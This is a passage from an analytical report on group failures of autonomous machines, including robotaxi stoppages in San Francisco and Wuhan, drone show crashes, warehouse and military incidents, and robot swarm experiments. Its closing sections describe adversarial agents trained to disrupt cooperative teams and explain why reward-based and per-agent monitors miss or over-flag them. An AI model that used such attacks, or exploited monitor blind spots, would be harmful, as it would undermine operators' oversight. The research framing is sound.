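The timing is less helpful because a late start fits both explanations. Waymo says its cars had no notable trouble at dark signals for the first few hours, and it gives no reason why that changed around 5 pm. A mobile phone mast running on backup batteries can also fail hours after mains power does. A record of when each car lost and regained its connection would settle the matter, but the filing contains none. Neither explanation accounts for the car that was in the firefighters' way at 2:20 pm, more than two and a half hours before the queue formed.

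There were also signs of a cascade. Smith noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have had to free particular cars before the rest could move. A resident told Fortune (2025) that five Waymo cars were crowding the junction outside his apartment. Blocked cars may also have needed help, as in the queueing model. No public record shows which car was behind which, so how much this added on 20 December is unknown.

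The city's reports peaked after Waymo suspended its service. This could be because the jam was reinforcing itself, or because residents were calling about cars that had been there for an hour. The suspension may also have added traffic by sending many cars towards the depots together. Mass Transit describes a widely shared video of mayhem outside one depot. Waymo says it brought the cars back in waves to avoid congestion.

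The blackout is therefore best classified as a shared-resource overload with a common trigger, followed by an unmeasured amount of cascading. A much smaller incident is a clearer example of a cascade. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* links to a video of three Waymo cars blocking a residential street. Two of them appear to have hit each other, and the third seems to have stopped because it sensed them, not because of a fault of its own.

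### Wuhan

Late on 31 March 2026, people in Wuhan began calling the police about driverless cars stopped in the middle of the road. The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese internet company Baidu. Reuters reported the next day that police blamed a "system failure" and were still investigating the cause. A traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped. Police said passengers had left the cars safely and nobody was hurt. The doors opened, but some passengers were afraid to step out into fast traffic, and local media reported that a few had stayed inside for nearly two hours.

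The most detailed explanation appeared a hundred days later in a Chinese news article, 凤凰网's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026). In this account, 80 to 100 cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform. That triggered a minimal-risk rule that stopped each car where it was, including on the city's second and third ring roads. Several vehicles ran into the back of stationary robotaxis. Passengers got no effective help from the emergency buttons or the phones in the rear screens, so traffic police had to get them out.

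It presents the lost connection as fact without naming an investigator or a document. The official position seems to have changed little since the first night. *우한 로보택시 집단 정지 사태* (김, 2026), a Korean newspaper article from mid-July, still says the police have provisionally concluded that there was a system malfunction. That could mean a broken network link, a crashed server or a faulty update.

If the cars did lose the cloud, the Wuhan stoppage was a common-cause failure. Cars on different ring roads stopped at about the same time, though they had no way to affect one another across the city. Enabling one car to pull over without the cloud would have helped only that car, while restoring the connection would have freed them all. The cloud platform may instead have failed under the cars' combined load, which would make the stoppage an overload failure. Nothing published supports this, but the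 term "system failure" does not rule it out.

In each rear-end collision, a robotaxi stopped and another vehicle ran into it, so the common cause also set off a short cascade. The article doesn't identify the vehicles that hit the robotaxis. If people were driving them, the failure spread beyond the fleet into ordinary traffic, and Baidu's logs would record only the robotaxi's side of each collision.

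The accounts also differ on how long the suspension lasted. 凤凰网 reports that it began on 1 April and that most of the cars were still under covers in remote car parks on 9 July. On 15 July, 김 wrote that Baidu was restoring the service in stages. On 23 July, San Vicente (2026) reported in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that robotaxis were authorised again in China after a suspension of several months. The Wuhan cars probably stood idle for more than three months, but it is unclear when they returned to service.

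### The Fourth of July

San Francisco's next jam needed no technical fault to start. More than 100,000 people came to the waterfront for fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge on 4 July 2026, then tried to leave by a few roads. SFist's *Uber Is Blaming Waymo For July 4th Traffic Fiasco In SF* (2026) reports that Uber emailed the city's supervisors, blaming Waymo for blocking key roads. Uber said in the email that two-thirds of its drivers in the Presidio, the park beside the bridge, were moving at 10 miles per hour or less at 9 pm. Uber competes with Waymo, and its figure measures the gridlock but doesn't show who caused it.

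Waymo's cars were part of the jam. KQED reported that a long line of them stood on Edie Road, which feeds a roundabout, and that more than 30 were stuck in the event's only parking area. Waymo confirmed that some cars ran out of battery and needed towing, but didn't say how many. City officials and transport campaigners told CBS News that tow trucks then got caught in the same traffic and that some removals took three or four hours (*San Francisco mayor urges state to tighten robotaxi regulations*). Cars also drove over lit fireworks that weekend, but that is a separate problem because each did so on its own.

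The jam began as a shared-resource overload, with too many vehicles on the same few roads. It became more like a cascade when batteries went flat. A car stuck for hours may run down its battery and then block part of the road, which prolongs the jam for the cars behind while their batteries drain too. A car with a dead battery is harder to remove than one waiting for a response from remote staff during a blackout, because remote staff cannot make it move.

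It is unclear how far this loop went. The line of cars on Edie Road was a cascade if the first car had a flat battery and blocked the healthy cars behind it, but a symptom of the overload if heavy traffic had stopped that car. Each car's battery level and position over the evening would show which happened. Rafael Mandelman, president of the city's Board of Supervisors, wanted powers to keep Waymo off the streets during big events, but he called the stalled cars only one part of a "stew of bad things".

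### When a safe stop becomes unsafe

In all three incidents, many of the cars behaved as their designers intended. A car should wait at a dark junction if it can't determine how to proceed safely, and it should not continue as normal after losing its connection. When one car stops, it usually causes other road users only a short delay, but a hundred cars stopping together can cause much greater disruption.

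Suppose an ambulance has to drive along 20 blocks in an area of 2,000 blocks, and a stopped car closes the block it is on. A single stopped car has a 1 per cent chance of being on the ambulance's route, but if a hundred cars stop at random places, the chance that at least one is on the route rises to 63 per cent. The ambulance can easily detour around one closed block, but with a hundred closures the detour may be blocked too. This example overstates the danger from cars that pull over properly, and understates it where robotaxis gather on the main streets that ambulances also use.

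An event that stops a whole fleet is often an emergency for the whole city, so the cars become obstacles when obstacles do the most harm. A single car that stops because of a worn part does so on a random day. The fleet stopped on 20 December, when, by SFMTA's figures, the emergency number received about 40 per cent more calls than on an average day, and the fire department received 58 per cent more over 24 hours. Citing the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, 김 likewise concludes from Wuhan that stopping can be the right response for one vehicle but a new hazard for a city when dozens of vehicles do it together.

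Part of the problem is that "minimal risk condition" is loosely defined. Smith has argued for years that SAE J3016, the industry's standard vocabulary for levels of driving automation, should set a minimum for what counts as one. In his view, a car should arguably be classed as level 3 rather than level 4 if it pauses in a moving lane, in a way no human driver would, while it waits for remote help. A level 4 car must handle its own failures rather than rely on a person to take over, as a level 3 car may. A draft Chinese standard would require much the same independence when communications or remote help fail.

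William Riggs, an engineering professor at the University of San Francisco, thinks the caution is the problem. He told CBS News that the cars could have pulled over without mobile service, but that regulators had insisted on a connection. He thinks less human involvement would make the cars safer. He has a point about Waymo's confirmation check, which protected against a rare bad crossing but helped cause a jam. But a car that asks for confirmation less often will sometimes make a mistake that nobody is there to correct. Weighing these risks requires knowing how often remote staff told a car not to go, and Waymo has not released that figure.

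### What the companies changed, and their safety record

Within days, Waymo began sending its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. By the end of January it had also installed an alert for sudden rises in cars' requests for help with dark signals, and a way to mark a blacked-out region so that cars there ask for help less often. At the March hearing it apologised, and described more training for its hotline staff and a system for handling urgent problems first.

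Most of these measures reduce the number of questions rather than adding staff to answer them. That is sensible, since a fleet cannot keep hundreds of staff idle for the next blackout. But the measures suit the trigger of the earlier incident, a blackout. Accounts of 4 July don't mention dark signals, so marking a blackout region would not have helped cars stuck in a crowd with draining batteries. The measures may work well in the next blackout, but the July jam is not evidence for or against that.

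Firefighters and police can take over a stalled Waymo and drive it out of the way, but this older safeguard may have failed in July. After the fireworks, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to the state's transportation secretary that these manual overrides reportedly "did not work as designed", according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026). Waymo replied that it had successfully supported some of the city's biggest events and was working with officials on the lessons. Future models could lack the safeguard. The city warned in SFMTA's *Opening Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) that emergency crews would have to tow any stalled vehicle built without human controls.

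Waymo's broader defence is its safety record. Its December blog post cited more than 100 million driverless miles, and Entrepreneur reported in July 2026, when the fleet had grown to nearly 4,000 cars, that Waymo claims 94 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Even if that figure is accurate, a crash rate per mile measures only how individual cars drive. It does not count a 40-minute delay to an ambulance stuck behind a stopped robotaxi. A fleet could therefore be much safer than human drivers on nearly every day of the year and still be a serious hazard on one or two.

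Waymo has called the blackout a novel challenge. A federal regulator rejected that kind of argument in a letter quoted by Entrepreneur, writing that emergency scenes are not "rare or extreme 'edge cases'". Philip Koopman of Carnegie Mellon University and Missy Cummings of George Mason University, who both study automated-system safety, told the Cyprus Mail that operators should face extra permit requirements once their fleets pass a certain size. Baidu has published much less than Waymo. It didn't immediately respond to Reuters after the Wuhan stoppage, and the detailed explanation came from the press.

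### What investigators could not learn

When the CPUC asked Waymo on 9 January 2026 how many cars had stalled and when, its representative declined to answer, citing trade secrets. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports sceptical chuckles from the audience. A judge then asked for written answers, and on 30 January Waymo released the counts, 829 cars and 1,593 stops, along with the timeline. It called the disclosure voluntary and limited to this event, and still claimed confidentiality for the same kind of data in its regular reports.

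A rival could use such data to estimate how often Waymo's cars need help, which is presumably what Waymo wants to hide. The city argues that stops on public roads are public facts, and that it can't plan for the next emergency without knowing where cars stopped and for how long. The taxi drivers' group SFTWA, whose members compete with robotaxis, called the confidentiality claims dubious. At the March hearing, Waymo again declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic, how many remote staff it has per car, or when it would have enough staff to answer faster.

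To tell the patterns apart, an outside investigator would need to know how long each stop lasted, when each car requested help and got an answer, and where each car was. The durations and times would separate cars that were waiting for a helper from cars that were waiting for traffic. The positions would show how many were stuck behind another robotaxi. Waymo presumably holds all of this data, so the obstacle in San Francisco is access. Outsiders do not know whether such records exist for Wuhan.

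In January Waymo asked CPUC staff to approve an updated passenger safety plan, which it needed before it could carry paying passengers in more of California. San Diego's transit system objected that the cars might block its buses and trolleys, and cited the blackout. In the CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), staff ruled that the objection was outside their review, because the Department of Motor Vehicles judges whether the cars can drive safely and wider policy belongs in a separate rulemaking. They did ask Waymo how it protects riders during major disruptions. Waymo replied on 15 May, seven weeks before the fireworks, by describing its incident teams, operational measures and messages to riders. Staff accepted the answer and approved the plan on 14 August without making any finding on what had stopped the cars in December. Waymo could start charging for driverless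 rides in the new areas the same day.

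## Accidents among warehouse robots, drones and military systems

The robotaxi companies largely decided how much to publish about their stoppages, but when drones fall near a crowd, a public agency usually investigates and publishes its findings. Some of the best records of machines failing in groups therefore come from drone light shows. Less public information is available about warehouse accidents, and even less about military ones.

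### The Orlando drone show

On 21 December 2024, 500 small drones took off beside Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida, for a holiday light show. Some collided almost immediately, and dozens fell. One hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, and he needed open-heart surgery.

Drones like these are barely agents, since each follows a path that software planned in advance and decides only how to stay on it and when to abort and land. They affect one another mainly by colliding.

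The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* reconstructs the last minutes before takeoff. About five drones failed to accept their launch data, so the crew worked on the Wi-Fi and had all 500 on the network about five minutes before the show. They then restarted the whole fleet, removed two drones that still showed faults and began the countdown. The drones did not rise in even layers as planned. The crew had never sent the file containing the final flight paths, and the centre of the show was not aligned with the drones on the ground.

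WFTV's *NTSB* (2026) and FOX 35's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) summarise the board's final report, released in September 2026. The show's centre was about 5 metres out of place, so the software assigned drones the wrong flight paths, and several crossed paths during takeoff. The show's heading was also off by about 7°, enough to shift a drone flying 100 metres from the centre by about 12 metres. The show as a whole ended up about 18 metres closer to the spectators. The board found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to position the centre over the launch site.

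This was mainly a common-cause failure. The drones flew where the software sent them, so replacing any one of them would have changed little, while correcting the centre would have kept their paths from crossing. The collisions then caused short cascades. According to FOX 35, the drone that hit the boy climbed to about 138 feet, hovered briefly and came down after its data showed an impact. It was probably working properly until another drone struck it.

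The same 7° error also moved the drones' geofence, a virtual boundary they should not cross, too close to the audience. The company had cut the fence's buffer from 5 metres to 1 metre twelve days earlier, but the pilot's laptop still had the old setting. In any fleet that takes both its routes and its boundary from one reference point, a single error can shift both. Measuring the boundary independently, on the ground, would catch the error.

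Each drone carried a memory card, and investigators received the cards from about 42 drones that the operator had recovered and one that the police had found. Another five drones probably sank in the lake. FOX 35 reported that 43 drones went out of control, which matches the number recovered but leaves out those five. If one of the five was in the first collision, half of the evidence about that collision is missing.

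WFTV reports that when the crew adjusted the show's centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the update. The other two may be the pair that the crew removed before takeoff, in which case they did no harm. If they flew, they were still using the old centre, and this may have been a second cause of some collisions.

The pilot had worked on about 300 shows in three years. He let this one continue because pausing it took several steps and might have created new hazards. The remaining drones landed safely. He later told investigators that another five or ten minutes and one more run through his checklist might have prevented the accident. The company now requires two certified pilots at every show, signed checklists, an independent check of the settings and larger safety zones.

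### Two shows in Australia

A show in Melbourne lost far more drones, 427 of the 500 launched. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Docklands drone swarm accident highlights importance of system knowledge, active alerting* (2025) describes how a pilot launched the swarm beside Victoria Harbour on 14 July 2023 and soon noticed that many drones were out of position. The drones began moving out over the water anyway, because that step was automatic. Errors on the control computer became more severe, and drones started to collide. The pilot ordered the swarm to hold position and tried to bring back the worst affected drones individually. During the hold, the computer lost contact with almost 400 drones, most of which came down in the harbour.

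The bureau found that wind above the drones' published limit hit them shortly after launch, triggering collisions and various technical errors. The control computer displayed the wind speed, but the pilot didn't know that, and the software could not raise an alarm about it. The wind was a common cause of the errors, although the bureau's chief commissioner said they "cascaded", which fairly describes what the screen showed. The collisions did cascade, since a drone blown off course can bring down one that was still flying properly. It is hard to judge how many of the 427 drones fell that way, because lost connections account for most of them and a collision can also cut a connection.

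The Orlando pilot carried on and the rest of his fleet survived, whereas the Melbourne pilot stopped the swarm and lost most of it. These outcomes don't show that carrying on is generally better. In Orlando, the damage seems to have ended once the drones left their crossed paths, but in Melbourne, holding still kept them in the wind. A pilot has perhaps a minute to choose, and the right choice depends on the cause, which investigators may need two years to establish.

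Stopping the fleet seems to have worked in Sydney, where 89 drones came down on 25 May 2026 during a Vivid festival show that uses up to 1,000. In a statement carried by Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video*, the operator, Skymagic, said its pilots froze the fleet in the air, assessed the problem and then brought back the unaffected drones.

A harbour worker quoted in Republic World's *Sydney Sky Show Spirals As 89 Drones Crash Into Cockle Bay* described drones dropping on the southern side of the bay, followed by "a cascading failure of the drones". Skymagic instead says that radio conditions changed after takeoff, leaving some drones unable to determine their position reliably and triggering their emergency landing routine. If that is right, no drone caused another to fail.

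The worker may have reported exactly what he saw. Failures that start in one place and move outwards usually suggest a cascade, but radio interference that is strongest at one end of a bay can produce the same pattern. The drones' logs should show which happened, because if a drone lost its position before any impact, a collision did not cause its failure. For now the public has only the operator's account. The ATSB said soon after the accident that it was gathering information.

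### The fire in Ocado's warehouse

The British online grocer Ocado uses robots that run along the top of a storage grid. On 16 July 2021, three of them collided at its warehouse in Erith, on the edge of London, and started a fire. According to London Fire Brigade's *Fire at commercial property* (2021), the first call came at 12:42 and the fire was under control by 02:17 the next morning. About 100 firefighters attended. Some 800 staff had already left the building, and there were no reports of injuries.

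At that point the brigade was still investigating the cause. Ten days later, Ocado Group's *Statement regarding incident at Erith Customer Fulfilment Centre* (2021) attributed the fire to the collision. It is still unclear why the robots collided, and no investigators' report is public. One robot may have stalled in front of the other two, which would make the collision a cascade. Alternatively, faulty routing software may have sent all three to the same spot, in which case none of them was defective. Records of the robots' commands and positions in the last few seconds before the collision would probably show which happened, if Ocado kept them.

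Fire spread at Erith, and it would have spread in much the same way from a single burning robot. People who cite the accident as proof that one robot's failure can spread through a warehouse are therefore going beyond the evidence.

The Erith fire is more informative about containment. It damaged less than 1 per cent of the grid, and the site was operating again on 18 July. Ocado attributes this to its fire protection measures, many of which it introduced after a safety review in 2019. Those measures did not depend on anyone knowing why the robots had collided. However, this is the company's own assessment, and the 100 firefighters presumably also helped limit the damage.

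### Two boats in a Navy test

In July 2025 the US Navy was testing autonomous boats off the coast of California when one of them stalled. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second boat hit its starboard side, vaulted over the deck and landed back in the water, according to an August 2025 Reuters report. DroneXL's *US Navy drone boat program faces crashes* (2025) identifies BlackSea Technologies as the maker of the moving boat and its rival Saronic as the maker of the stalled one. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) describes footage of the BlackSea boat approaching at high speed and hitting a wave just before it rode up over the Saronic boat.

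On this account, the collision was a one-step cascade in which the Saronic boat stalled and another boat hit it. If the Saronic boat had kept moving, the other would probably have missed it. But the second boat also has a fault, because it failed to avoid a stationary object in open water, and it might hit a fishing boat the same way. A forensic tool designed to find the first agent that failed would correctly identify the stalled boat, but repairing the other boat may be more urgent.

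The public account could still change, because it rests on videos and on what a dozen people familiar with the programme told reporters. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025), which summarises the Reuters report, also mentions communication failures and human error. If one broken radio link both stalled the first boat and left the second without an order to turn, the two failures had the same cause. To check this, investigators would need logs with synchronised clocks from two competing manufacturers.

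Weeks earlier, in a separate test, an accident with another autonomous BlackSea boat, which was under tow, threw the captain of a support boat into the water. This accident involved only one autonomous boat, so it isn't evidence of failures spreading between autonomous boats, though news reports often mention the two accidents together.

### Patriot batteries in Iraq

The US Army's Patriot system shoots down missiles and aircraft. Its computers classify whatever the radar detects and show the results as icons on a screen. MIT Technology Review explains that the system also sends friendly planes a coded challenge, and their reply should identify them. The armed forces call this "identification friend or foe" (IFF).

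During the invasion of Iraq in March and April 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The system had classified one plane as a ballistic missile and the other as a missile that homes in on radars. In a third incident, the pilot of a US F-16 mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy one and fired on it.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, identified several shortfalls. Identification friend or foe (IFF) systems had performed very poorly, as they had in many training exercises before the war. Patriot batteries, radar aircraft and warships were not reliably combining their sensor data, so a battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with only a weak link to its own battalion headquarters. The Patriot system also ran largely automatically, and its operators had learned to trust it.

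That last arrangement suits a heavy missile attack. But the Iraq campaign involved nine engagements with enemy missiles and about 41,000 coalition flights. If software misclassified one friendly flight in 1,000 as a missile, it would raise 41 false alarms alongside the nine real ones, and a crew that trusted every alarm would be wrong about four times in five. Patriot's error rate was far lower, but even a very small rate was dangerous with so many friendly planes in the air.

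The Army acknowledged in a briefing that Patriot control officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and had lost some of the skills they needed to track aircraft, according to Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). It also called for better ways for air-defence controllers to talk directly to planes.

In each of the two shootdowns, a Patriot battery destroyed a healthy aircraft. Both involved a poor IFF system and a way of operating that did not fit the war. They were not a cascade among batteries, and no public account suggests that one battery's mistake led to the other's.

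The F-16 incident was closer to a cascade. According to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked the fighter, which bombed a radar in response. One side's mistake provoked the other's, although they were allies and had not communicated. Nobody was hurt, and the incident went no further.

These batteries suffered from too little connection, although failures usually spread more easily when agents are tightly coupled. With data from another radar, a crew might have recognised that its "missile" was a fighter. But with better links, one battery could also pass a false target to its neighbours, and several might then fire at it. The Defense Science Board wanted both better links and more control for operators. Better links would help operators use that control well, because they can sensibly overrule the computer only when they have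 information that it lacks.

### Why military evidence is thin

The public part of the Board's findings on Patriot fills about three pages, and the full report is classified. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a detailed account of how Patriot confuses planes with missiles would help an enemy. But it means outsiders cannot tell how much each shortfall contributed to each shootdown, or check whether the panel overlooked something.

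The armed forces mostly investigate their own accidents and choose what to release. US Central Command posted the results of its Patriot inquiries online, but the public learned of the Navy boat collision because somebody gave a video to a news agency.

Even people with access to the secret material can lack evidence. The Defense Science Board wrote of the 2003 incidents that "there is often insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure". The same problem existed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews did not routinely run Patriot control units with data recorders, apparently because of concerns that the recorders might cause malfunctions. Even if every document from that war were declassified, an analyst could not determine from them what a particular radar had detected.

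### The "flash war" argument

The incident between the F-16 and the Patriot battery ended after one mistake on each side. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official who wrote the preface to *Patriot Wars* (2017), a study of the Patriot's automation by the think tank CNAS, has warned of a much longer exchange between machines. He calls it a "flash war", after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped to drive US share prices down sharply within minutes before they largely recovered. His warning is about a possible event that nobody has observed so far.

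In one scenario, rival armed forces automate their weapons because the slower side expects to lose. Each side keeps its software secret, so neither can test how the two systems will behave together. In a crisis, one system misreads a movement and responds, the other responds to that, and the fighting grows beyond what commanders intended before they understand what is happening. During the 2010 flash crash, an automatic five-second pause in one futures market helped end the fall in prices, but two countries at war have no shared authority that can pause both sides' weapons.

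As in the mathematics of a line of cars, rapid escalation requires machines that respond with more force than they receive, as well as machines that respond quickly. Suppose two systems respond to each other every ten seconds. If each response is 20 per cent stronger than the last, the thirtieth, after five minutes, is about 237 times as strong as the original provocation. If each is 10 per cent weaker, the thirtieth is about 4 per cent as strong and the exchange has practically died out.

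Critics doubt that armed forces would field such machines. Commanders dislike weapons they can't control, and they can limit what a system does without approval, for example by letting it shoot down incoming missiles but not attack the launcher. The time ships and aircraft take to arrive also slows escalation, and a system that has fired all its missiles has to stop. People can escalate by mistake too. The F-16 had a human pilot, and a well-designed machine might not have fired.

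These objections are strongest for large forces far apart. They are weaker for computer attacks, which don't require moving forces by sea, and for swarms of boats or drones already within range of each other. Commanders may also remove a peacetime limit in a crisis, when they fear that the other side has removed its own. The 2003 incidents lend some support to one part of Scharre's argument, that automated weapons can misjudge a situation faster than their crews correct them. They provide little evidence about whether two opposing systems would keep escalating, because in both shootdowns one aircraft was destroyed and nobody shot back.

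### Mechanisms and rates

One well-documented accident can establish a failure mechanism. In Orlando, the error that shifted the show's position also shifted the geofence, which shows that a geofence does not protect a crowd from every position error.

Establishing an accident rate takes much more evidence. If the Orlando accident was the only one in the pilot's 300 or so shows, his record is consistent, by the usual statistical standard, with any rate from about one accident in 12,000 shows to one in 54. Even this range is probably too pessimistic, since his record attracted attention only because he had an accident.

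The same kind of selection bias affects all these cases. If the three robots at Erith had collided without catching fire, the public would probably never have heard about it. The many faults that stop after one machine leave even less trace, but an operator would have to count them to find out how often faults spread.

The cases also can't show whether common causes outnumber cascades. Common causes dominate in the three light shows, as one would expect when all the drones follow one plan from one control system. Robots that choose their own routes share fewer instructions and react to each other more, so cascades could account for a much larger share of their failures.

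For Patriot, we can at least estimate a shootdown rate, but it depends on what we divide by. Two shootdowns in 41,000 flights is one in about 20,000. The Defense Science Board instead divided by the possible encounters between those flights and the roughly 60 Patriot units, which gives one in about 1.2 million. The risk per flight that came within range of a battery would be more useful to a pilot, but the published figures do not include the number of those flights.

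## Experiments that make one agent fail in a simulated or robotic team

In these experiments, researchers choose which agent fails and how, then compare the team's behaviour with and without the fault. Unlike accident records, the results include faults that did no wider harm. Most experiments use teams of two to ten small wheeled robots or computer game characters.

### A live robot can do more harm than a dead one

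Bjerknes and Winfield's *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* studied ten small robots (e-pucks) that had to move together towards an infrared beacon. Each robot's sensor registered only whether the beacon was in view or hidden behind another robot, not where it was. Each robot avoided close neighbours, and turned back towards the group after 2.5 seconds without having to avoid one. Robots that could see the beacon kept slightly further from their neighbours than those that couldn't, which moved the group slowly towards the beacon. The method needs at least five working robots.

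The researchers then disabled robots in two ways. A dead robot lost all power and became an obstacle. A partly failed robot lost only its motors and kept flashing the infrared signal that the others used to find the group. The table gives the average time the rest of the swarm took to get clear, over ten runs for each type of failure.

| Fault | Time to get clear |
|---|---|
| None (time to move the same distance) | 328 seconds |
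| One dead robot | 387 seconds |
| Two dead robots | 453 seconds |
| One robot with failed motors | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with failed motors | 1,279 seconds, but the swarm reached the beacon in only six of ten runs |

One completely failed robot delayed the swarm by about a minute, and one partly failed robot delayed it by about nine. The partly failed robot couldn't move but kept signalling, and the others were held back because they still treated it as part of the group. Some healthy robots never got away. When two robots lost their motors, as many as three healthy ones stayed behind with them, which makes this a short cascade.

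### Why a bigger swarm can be less reliable

A larger swarm has more spare robots, so one might expect it to be more reliable. Bjerknes and Winfield's model gives the opposite result. It assumes that a swarm of N robots works as long as at least k of them do. If each robot is still working after time t with probability p = e^(−t/M), where M is the average time before a robot fails, the swarm's reliability is

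R = Σ C(N, i) pⁱ (1 − p)^(N − i), summed from i = k to N,

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots from N. They took M to be eight hours, from another team's failure records for 13 robots.

They set k at 90 per cent of N because the swarm always recovered when one robot in ten partially failed, but not always when two did. They took t to be the time the swarm needs to get clear of a failed robot. A swarm's width grows with the square root of N and its speed falls by the same factor, so t grows in proportion to N. Ten robots took a measured 879 seconds, or 87.9 seconds per robot.

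With ten robots, t is about 15 minutes, each robot has a 3 per cent chance of failing in that time, and R is 97 per cent. With forty robots, t is 59 minutes and each robot's chance of failing is 11.5 per cent. On average, 4.6 robots fail, but the swarm can tolerate only four, so R drops to about 51 per cent. A swarm of a hundred robots would almost never work.

The result depends heavily on the value of k, which comes from tests on ten robots. If a swarm of forty could tolerate eight failures instead of four, R would be 96 per cent. Ten recoveries in ten runs is also weak evidence that a swarm can always survive one partial failure, since the true rate of permanent breakdown could still be as high as about a quarter. Bjerknes and Winfield acknowledge that their estimate may not hold for larger swarms.

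The kind of failure matters at least as much. The complete failure of two robots did no lasting damage to the ten-robot swarm, which took 387 seconds to move clear of a single failed robot. With these figures, the same formula gives a forty-robot swarm a reliability above 99.9 per cent. If the robots failed just as often but lost only their motors, the swarm would have about an even chance of working.

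None of this applies to robots that work separately. On the invented campus, an extra delivery robot is useful even if the other ten never cooperate with it, as long as it stays out of their way.

Millard (2016) accepts that adding robots cannot solve the problem of partial failures, and proposes that robots detect faults in each other. A swarm could then shut down a partly failed robot, which would do less harm switched off. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) considers this remedy feasible, but warns that a swarm may run out of working robots on a long mission. It also identifies gradual degradation as one of the most common causes of failure, whereas the motors in Bjerknes and Winfield's robots failed suddenly.

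Spotting the faulty robot is difficult. Shefi et al. explain that a robot can estimate its neighbours' speed from its own and so recognise one that has stopped or slowed. But robots are poor at measuring their own motion, and a robot that misjudges its own speed will also misjudge its neighbours'.

### One bad agent in a learned team

In experiments on teams of trained agents, researchers usually make one agent act badly on purpose, as if an attacker had taken control of it. Shefin and colleagues credit earlier work, including *Weaponizing actions in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Liu and colleagues, 2022), with the idea that one such agent can disrupt a whole team.

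In *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested attacks on physical robots. Ten newer-model e-pucks had learned in simulation to gather in one place. The researchers gave one robot a harmful policy produced by each attack method and ran each method ten times in an indoor arena. The compromised robot could not alter what the others sensed or read their policies, so it could influence them only by moving. With four older methods, it wandered off and the other nine gathered as usual. With the new method, one of the nine joined the compromised robot instead of the group.

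Li and colleagues call this the first successful attack of its kind on a real robot swarm. The effect was small, though, and eight of the nine healthy robots still gathered. One bad agent did much more damage in the strategy game StarCraft II, where a team of ten soldiers faced eleven. The healthy soldiers could still move and shoot, but they lost their coordination. They split into two groups, and the first group died before the second arrived. The survivors then shot at different enemies instead of concentrating their fire.

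A worst-case fault can be far more harmful than a random one. *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kazari, Shereen and Dán, 2025) compared the two in simulated tasks. In one, ten pistons work together to move a ball. The team's reward fell by 12 per cent when one piston moved at random, and by 64 per cent when it followed a policy trained to do as much damage as possible. In a game of tag, the losses were 33 and 36 per cent respectively. A worst-case test may therefore greatly exaggerate the harm from ordinary faults in one task but barely do so in another.

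Timing also matters, though less consistently. Shefin and colleagues made one agent take equally bad actions at two moments, one when their analysis of the critic suggested that a teammate was sensitive to it and one when it did not. They used teams of three and five in a navigation task and a team of three in StarCraft II. In the navigation task, the teammate's policy stayed unstable longer after the action taken at the sensitive moment in 71 to 82 per cent of pairs. In StarCraft II the figure was 55 to 60 per cent, not far above the 50 per cent expected by chance.

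### Why team reward is a poor alarm

The simplest monitor would track the team's total reward and raise an alarm when it dropped. Suppose each of the ten campus robots delivers 20 parcels a day, and the fleet's total normally varies by about 15 either way. If one robot slows to half speed, the total drops by 10, which is within the normal variation. Even if the total dropped by 40, the operator would not know which robot to inspect. Healthy robots can also mask a fault by taking on the extra deliveries until they run out of spare capacity.

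The beacon experiment shows the same problem with real measurements. One dead robot delayed the swarm by 59 seconds on average, but the baseline time had a standard deviation of 174 seconds, so an observer who only timed the swarm would usually miss the failure.

Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues argue in *On Diagnostics for Understanding Agent Training Behaviour in Cooperative MARL* that relying on team rewards alone can hide how individual agents behave. Their paper is about training, when researchers have access to the reward. After deployment, an operator may not be able to calculate the reward until the job is over, which is too late to prevent a collision.

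Shefin and colleagues used the same pairs of bad actions to test whether reward is a good signal of vulnerability. If it were, reward should have fallen more after the action at the sensitive moment, but it did so in only 48 to 62 per cent of pairs, depending on the task and training method. They conclude that reward misses vulnerabilities that their measure reveals.

In some pairs, reward may instead have shown no extra damage because there was none. Shefin and colleagues used their own analysis to decide which moments were sensitive, and an agent's policy can become unstable without the team doing any worse. The stronger argument against relying on reward is that it is noisy, often late and does not identify the faulty agent.

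### Detectors that watch individual teammates

The alternative is to monitor each agent's actions. In *LSTM-Based Anomalous Behavior Detection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lischke, Rahman and colleagues combined two neural networks, one trained on examples of normal and bad behaviour and the other to predict each agent's next actions. In tests on teams of two or three agents in two simple simulated worlds and StarCraft II, the system caught 83 to 99 per cent of bad actions.

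It also raised many false alarms. When the bad agent misbehaved a quarter of the time, only 28 to 71 per cent of alarms were correct, and the figure was below 40 per cent in five of the six tests. A detector that raised an alarm at every step would be correct about 25 per cent of the time, so the worst result is barely better than that. Lischke and colleagues argue that missed attacks matter more than false alarms, and want a person to check alarms from the first network. But several of these results imply that the system flagged roughly half of all normal steps, and a person could not keep up with that many alarms.

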